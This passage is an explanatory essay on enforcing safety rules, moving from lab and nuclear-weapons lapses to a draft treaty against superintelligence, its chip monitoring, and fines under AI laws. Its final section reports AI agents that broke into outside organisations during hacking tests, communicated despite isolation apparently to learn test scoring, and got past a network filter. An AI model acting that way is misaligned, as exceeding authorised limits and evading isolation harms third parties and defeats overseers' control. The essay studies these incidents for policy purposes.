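A Defense Department review found no single person to blame and cited the lack of an agreed scientific standard for killing spores and checking that they were dead. A later Army investigation was harsher and criticised complacency among Dugway's leaders. Without an agreed standard, much of the failure could have happened even if staff had followed the laboratory's procedures perfectly, and stricter punishment for breaking those procedures would not have made them work.

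### Misplaced warheads and copied answers

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached six cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber without realising that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The bomber sat overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several people in a row had skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake, and investigators found that staff had replaced the official procedures with informal ones.

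The warheads were not armed, so the main dangers were theft and a crash that could scatter plutonium. The Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads after it emerged that the service had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

The violations continued under closer oversight. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators at one point suspected 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, of cheating or knowing about it. The Air Force removed nine commanders from their posts.

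The pass mark on the tests for US nuclear missile officers was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers believed they needed 100%, and some cheated. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a climate of stress and fear created by the demand for perfection. Because of the cheating, commanders could learn almost nothing from the scores about what their crews knew. An inspectorate that demands a perfect record from laboratories may likewise get a falsified one.

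### Orders for dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of the 38 suppliers they tested failed to stop an order they should have stopped.

Screening was largely voluntary at the time. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025, and in early 2026 American senators introduced a bill to require screening.

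A funding condition doesn't cover customers who take no government money, and they may be the ones to worry about. Screening also comes close to the weakest-link rule. If the failure rate among the 38 suppliers fell from 95% to 5%, that would be an extraordinary improvement by the standards of most law enforcement, but two suppliers would still fill the order. A legal duty on every supplier is therefore worth much more than a promise from most of them.

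### The case for forgiving mistakes

Many safety experts favour a "just culture", in which people can report their own mistakes without punishment unless they behaved recklessly. They argue that an organisation needs to hear about near misses, and that people who expect punishment will keep quiet.

In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash persuaded American regulators to set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to send their reports to the agency that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty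 if it involved no crime or accident.

Denmark's air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports of mistakes a year. After a 2001 law protected people who reported mistakes and kept their names confidential, the controllers filed more than 900 in a year. They surely weren't making 60 times as many mistakes, so nearly all mistakes must have gone unreported before the law.

More reports do not prove that flying became safer, because someone still has to read them and fix the problems. At Davis-Besse, there was plenty of information about rust, but nobody acted on it. Still, a regulator cannot fix a problem it never hears about, and heavy damages for near misses would discourage firms from reporting them.

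### The case for punishing violations

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ordinary workplaces. Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied federal safety inspections of Pennsylvania factories. Injuries fell by about 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but inspections without a penalty had no clear effect. The penalized factories may have differed in other ways, such as having more hazards that were easy to remove.

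*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided that weakness by studying workplaces in California that the state had chosen for inspection at random. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces. This supports inspection, but the study can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the visit. Both studies also concern common injuries, which a company can count and learn from.

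When an organisation excuses a problem and nothing goes wrong, people come to see the problem as normal, as happened with the Challenger shuttle and the Davis-Besse reactor. Forgiveness might therefore increase the number of violations even as it uncovers more of them.

Strict enforcement can deter violations but also discourage people from reporting them. Suppose technicians at a group of laboratories take 100 dangerous shortcuts a year under a lenient policy and report 60 of them, which managers correct in time, leaving 40 uncorrected. Under a strict policy they take only 50 shortcuts but report just five, leaving 45. Leniency is slightly safer here, although it produces twice as many violations. If strictness cut the shortcuts to 40 and technicians still reported a tenth of them, only 36 would remain uncorrected, and strictness would be safer.

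Nobody has measured these quantities at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and they probably differ between tasks. Radar shows a pilot's wrong turn, so leniency toward the pilot adds less information than leniency toward a technician who forgot to decontaminate a sample while working alone.

### Separating honest mistakes from concealment

A regulator can avoid much of the conflict by separating its response to the person from its response to the danger. Punishing people who report problems discourages reports. Deviance became normal at NASA and Davis-Besse because the shuttle kept flying and the reactor kept running. A regulator can thank the engineer who finds rust on a reactor lid and still close the reactor the same day.

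For the person, a workable rule depends on what they knew and whether they were honest about it:

| Conduct | Response to the person |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake, promptly reported | No punishment |
| A shortcut that colleagues also take | Retraining at first, with managers answerable for allowing it |
| Knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk | Punishment, even if no harm followed |
| Hiding a violation or falsifying a record | Punishment, even if the original violation was minor |

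The response to a violation should not depend on whether anyone was hurt. A 2014 European aviation regulation similarly protects people who report safety problems, unless they committed wilful misconduct or showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk.

Shortcuts that everybody takes are the hardest to judge. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposed a "substitution test", under which blaming an individual makes little sense if a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing in the same situation. But the test gives the wrong answer when a whole group has drifted into bad habits. At Malmstrom, where investigators suspected nearly half of the launch officers, a typical colleague might well have shared the answers too. It is better to compare the person with a competent outsider who understands the danger. If a colleague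 might have taken the shortcut but the outsider would have refused, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who let the habit spread.

Companies also need a reason to report their own employees, and the NRC gives them one. It can excuse a company from a formal notice, even for a wilful violation, if the company found the violation and promptly reported it, the employee responsible was low-ranking, no manager was involved, poor supervision was not a cause, and the company responded firmly enough to deter others. The head of enforcement must approve each exception.

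Leniency towards honest reports also lowers the penalty needed to deter concealment. Suppose a technician would pay $200 to avoid the awkward afternoon that follows reporting a mistake, and inspectors discover 10% of the mistakes that technicians hide. By Becker's comparison, the penalty for hiding a mistake must exceed $2,000 to make honesty the better choice. If the laboratory also fined technicians $5,000 for each mistake they reported, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $52,000, which many technicians could not pay.

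A regulator that relies on companies to report their own mistakes cannot safely stop inspecting for the ones they hide. If the chance of discovery fell from 10% to 1%, the penalty for concealment would need to exceed $20,000, even with no fine for honest reports.

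## Rules for advanced AI

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have less information than nuclear inspectors, who know where a reactor is and broadly what could go wrong there. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and a building full of computers can look the same whether the computers are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden system. Some researchers have still drafted a treaty that treats a single violation as potentially fatal to everyone, but the laws governments have passed are much more modest.

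### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt on building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

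Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers in a program until it performs well. This takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations have generally produced more capable systems. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do, so the treaty limits calculations and chips, which inspectors can count.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
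|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing system with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and supervised building |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the training limit would be very slow for anyone who stayed within the chip limit.

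The ban would cover some training that companies already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods, but they describe all their figures as guesses. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate the limits would soon be too high, so the treaty would also ban research into better methods.

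The United States and China would run the treaty together. A country that broke the rules would usually face sanctions first, but as a last resort other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

The draft's inspection rules have a serious gap. The United States and China must both agree to any search of a suspected site, so either could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, a requested search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. The two powers could still spy on each other, and any member could act on credible evidence. But if either power refused a search, a rival government might have to choose between trusting it and attacking it.

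### Whether partial membership can work

Scher and colleagues write that a "breakout", in which somebody builds superintelligence before others can stop them, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". This is the most extreme case of harm from a single violation. Yet MIRI, defending the same treaty, says that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker".

The two claims are compatible if countries outside the treaty cannot build superintelligence. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition of these countries and China could refuse to sell chips to anyone else, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Nearly all countries with many chips must therefore join the treaty, but the others need not.

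Countries outside the agreement could still pose a risk even with few chips. MIRI acknowledges that researchers might move to these countries and that members might secretly send forbidden work there. It also acknowledges that better methods might eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though it expects this to take many years. It grants that a pause that doesn't cover every country cannot fully remove the risk.

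The size of the remaining risk matters because Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. If outsiders had a 2% chance each year of building a fatal system, then by the formula for repeated risks, the cumulative chance would pass 10% in the sixth year and reach about 33% after 20 years. To keep it below 10% for 20 years, the annual chance would have to be about 0.5% or less.

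A treaty with partial membership could fail that test and still be well worth having. If the annual chance of catastrophe without the treaty were 10%, the risk over 20 years would be 88%, and cutting that to 33% would make the world much safer.

A member might also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or destroy its large groups of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice instead, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about four months. A country that feared being overtaken by an outsider could then leave in time to respond. The shorter period would make governments more willing to join, but would give the other members less time to react if one left to race. Neither period would stop a government prepared to leave without notice, as North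 Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty suggests.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a forbidden project can become before a treaty of this kind stops working. They call this size the enforcement breaking point. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.)

To enforce limits on chips, inspectors have to prevent misuse of the chips they already watch, make sure that new chips go to supervised buildings, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first. Inspectors can still watch known chips, and they can cut off a building's electricity if they lose confidence in their monitoring. Governments could also halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Neither measure helps to find an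 undeclared site, and smaller sites are harder to find because they use less power, employ fewer people and look more like their neighbours.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, suggest how much is already known:

| Advanced AI chips worldwide | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
| In buildings that Epoch AI located | About 3 million (15%) |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
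| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million |

Of the 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The 15% figure understates what inspectors could find, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public information.

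One estimate is that investigators would find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s if the owners did not deliberately conceal them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and even a site several times larger might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it. The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, 1/625 of the 10,000-chip figure. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform the forbidden 10^24 operations in little more than a day. The 16-chip rule would therefore constrain companies that declare their chips or fear an informer, but inspectors could not rely on finding the others.

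The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. But the figure may also matter less each year. If the operations needed for a dangerous system fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 16 in about six years. If the research ban halved the pace of improvement, this would take about 12 years. Even a well-run treaty might therefore hold for a decade and then fail, so a halt lasting several decades depends heavily on the research ban, which is harder to verify than chip counts.

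### When a state gains by cheating

Inspectors have less to find if governments don't want to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival powers that have agreed to restrain AI. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the other finds out and both start racing. The winner gets U and the loser gets nothing. There is also a probability P that the race ends in a catastrophe, which leaves both sides with nothing. If W is the chance that the first side to cheat wins the race, cheating does not pay as long as

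U × (1 − P) × W < 1

They assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating then pays only if the cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. Rapid detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the rival starts racing soon afterwards, so the agreement is stable. The result changes a great deal with the value of winning:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Chance of winning needed if winning is worth 1.5 | If worth 2 | If worth 5 |
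|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 51% | 20% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 22% |
| 30% | 95% | 71% | 29% |
| 60% | Cheating never pays | Cheating never pays | 50% |

Changing the risk from 1% to 10% makes surprisingly little difference, while raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 5 makes cheating attractive even to a side that expects to lose. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable, but they say the value would be between 2 and 10 if governments wanted territory and resources in simple proportion to the amount. A government that hopes to dominate the world and one that mainly wants to be left alone could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still behave differently. (The paper also gives a level of risk above which cheating never pays, 1/U, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For a value of 1.5, that is 33% instead of 67%.)

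The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats losing the race as no better than extinction. Most governments would prefer being weaker than their rival to everyone dying. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a government would need a 68% chance of winning to justify cheating, down from 74%.

Agreements are also harder to start when one side is ahead. If winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would want to join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Otherwise, the weaker side would have to offer concessions.

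Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on chips with a tamper-resistant processor, which could either prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work. Blocking prevents violations instead of only revealing them, but if one side secretly bypassed the lock, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheater might build up a long lead. Chips that only report what they do leave both sides free to respond to a violation, although this could set off a sudden and dangerous race.

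### Whether a pause needs much enforcement

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rational governments would need little coercion to stay out of a race to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of a system able to defeat any army, or a few officials might use it to take power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer not to race as long as it believed the other was also holding back.

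Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose a race, but they set out the assumptions of its supporters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every mental skill.) Both papers use illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
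|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With the scores in the first row, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Inspections could then be far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman expect enforcement would rarely be needed. With the scores in the second row, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust alone can't sustain an agreement.

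The disagreement is about whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's answer is convincing for a government that thinks a race would probably end in war or loss of control. A government that put those risks at 1% might see its situation as the second row describes. Even with the first row's scores, two frightened countries could both race because each expected the other to. The weakest-link games are somewhat encouraging, since pairs of players usually learned to trust each other, but the large groups did not.

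This also explains why two groups that both fear superintelligence disagree so much about force. Katzke and Futerman describe well-informed, rational states, while the MIRI researchers want a treaty that would also stop a reckless state. If a single project could be fatal, it is not enough to show that most governments would have no reason to start one.

### The case that a pause is unworkable

Supporters of a race think that waiting for an agreement would let a hostile country win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the survival of the free world was at stake in competition with China. That year an American congressional commission recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing might be justified if the rival were certain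 to race, but that the rival is not certain to race, and that one country's decision affects the other's.

The practical objections to a pause are harder to answer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They also acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's computers, so their main reason to comply would be to avoid the damage to their reputation from breaking their word. That may not deter a country much if it could gain military supremacy by breaking the agreement.

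A pause would also delay any medical or economic benefits that members who obeyed it might get from better AI, and the more valuable those benefits seemed, the more tempted members would be to leave. These objections are strong against a permanent halt that relies on trust, but weaker against a pause of a few years while forbidden projects still need thousands of chips that only a few factories can make.

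The case for the treaty depends heavily on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million of the eight billion people alive today, and almost any feasible treaty would be worthwhile. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 people, without counting future generations, and a halt that delayed new medicines for decades might cause more deaths than it prevented. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. These answers are opinions about an unprecedented event, and respondents may have had different scenarios in mind.

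The other conclusions differ in whether and how they depend on the risk. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the result depends on the risk governments perceive, not the actual risk, and the value they place on winning can matter more. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but the voluntary restraint they hope for requires governments to consider a race very dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point doesn't depend on the danger, because a small hidden site is just as hard to find if the system inside is harmless.

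### Fines under existing laws

Governments have not adopted a treaty like this one, but several have begun to regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems. The European Union's AI Act covers far more than catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly target large developers and severe accidents.

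| Law | Maximum fine for a developer of advanced models | Harm the rules are meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | "Systemic" risks, with no fixed amount of damage |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage |

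(The European maximum rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover for practices that the Act bans completely, such as some kinds of social scoring.)

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The highest European fine for such a company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before signing the law.

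Suppose the same company could release a new model one day earlier by skipping a safety test it had promised to run, and that the model would increase its revenue by 10%. The extra day would be worth about $5.5 million. By Becker's comparison, California's fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The European fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 1%.

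The American laws penalise a violation even if no disaster follows, as deterrence theory recommends when a company could never pay for the disaster. Victims can also sue, and a company might fear bad publicity more than the fine. But the maximum fines alone are too small to change a decision worth many millions of dollars. Legislators could raise them without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

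### Promises that companies made

Before these laws, governments relied mostly on voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

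These scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it said nothing about it. Silence is still a problem, because when outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps its promises, its rivals have little reason to keep theirs.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, with no penalty for breaking the pledge. The company disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power.

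Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, openly changed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the logic of the second row of scores above, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, they become less likely to stop as the competition gets closer.

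California's SB 53 gives AI developers' safety promises some legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. The developer can still drop a promise that has become inconvenient by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### When the violators were AI systems

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

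METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Counting 700 violators exaggerates the number of separate failures, because copies of the same model tend to share its faults. Their violations are therefore much more closely correlated than those of 700 people would be. A fault that appears in one copy may appear in hundreds at once, so a long record without incident could end very suddenly. Fines can only give the company a reason to build and test its agents more carefully, since they can't deter the agents directly.

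Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Neither company is known to have intended these failures, but three months is a long time for an intrusion to go unreported if the next one might do serious damage.

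OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also halted outside hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI had to pause work again the next month. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model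 planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are evidence that competing companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. They do not show that a company would accept a long pause, since the August ones lasted only weeks. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. A second escape within a month of restarting suggests that OpenAI's first improvements were not enough.

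The official response was slower. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. By early October, none of the inquiries had led to a reported fine.

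As in aviation, penalties make more sense for a company that hid an incident, or restarted dangerous work without fixing the cause, than for one that promptly reported an accident. But regulators can respond only if they hear about the incident, and SB 53's reporting rules are weak. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone.
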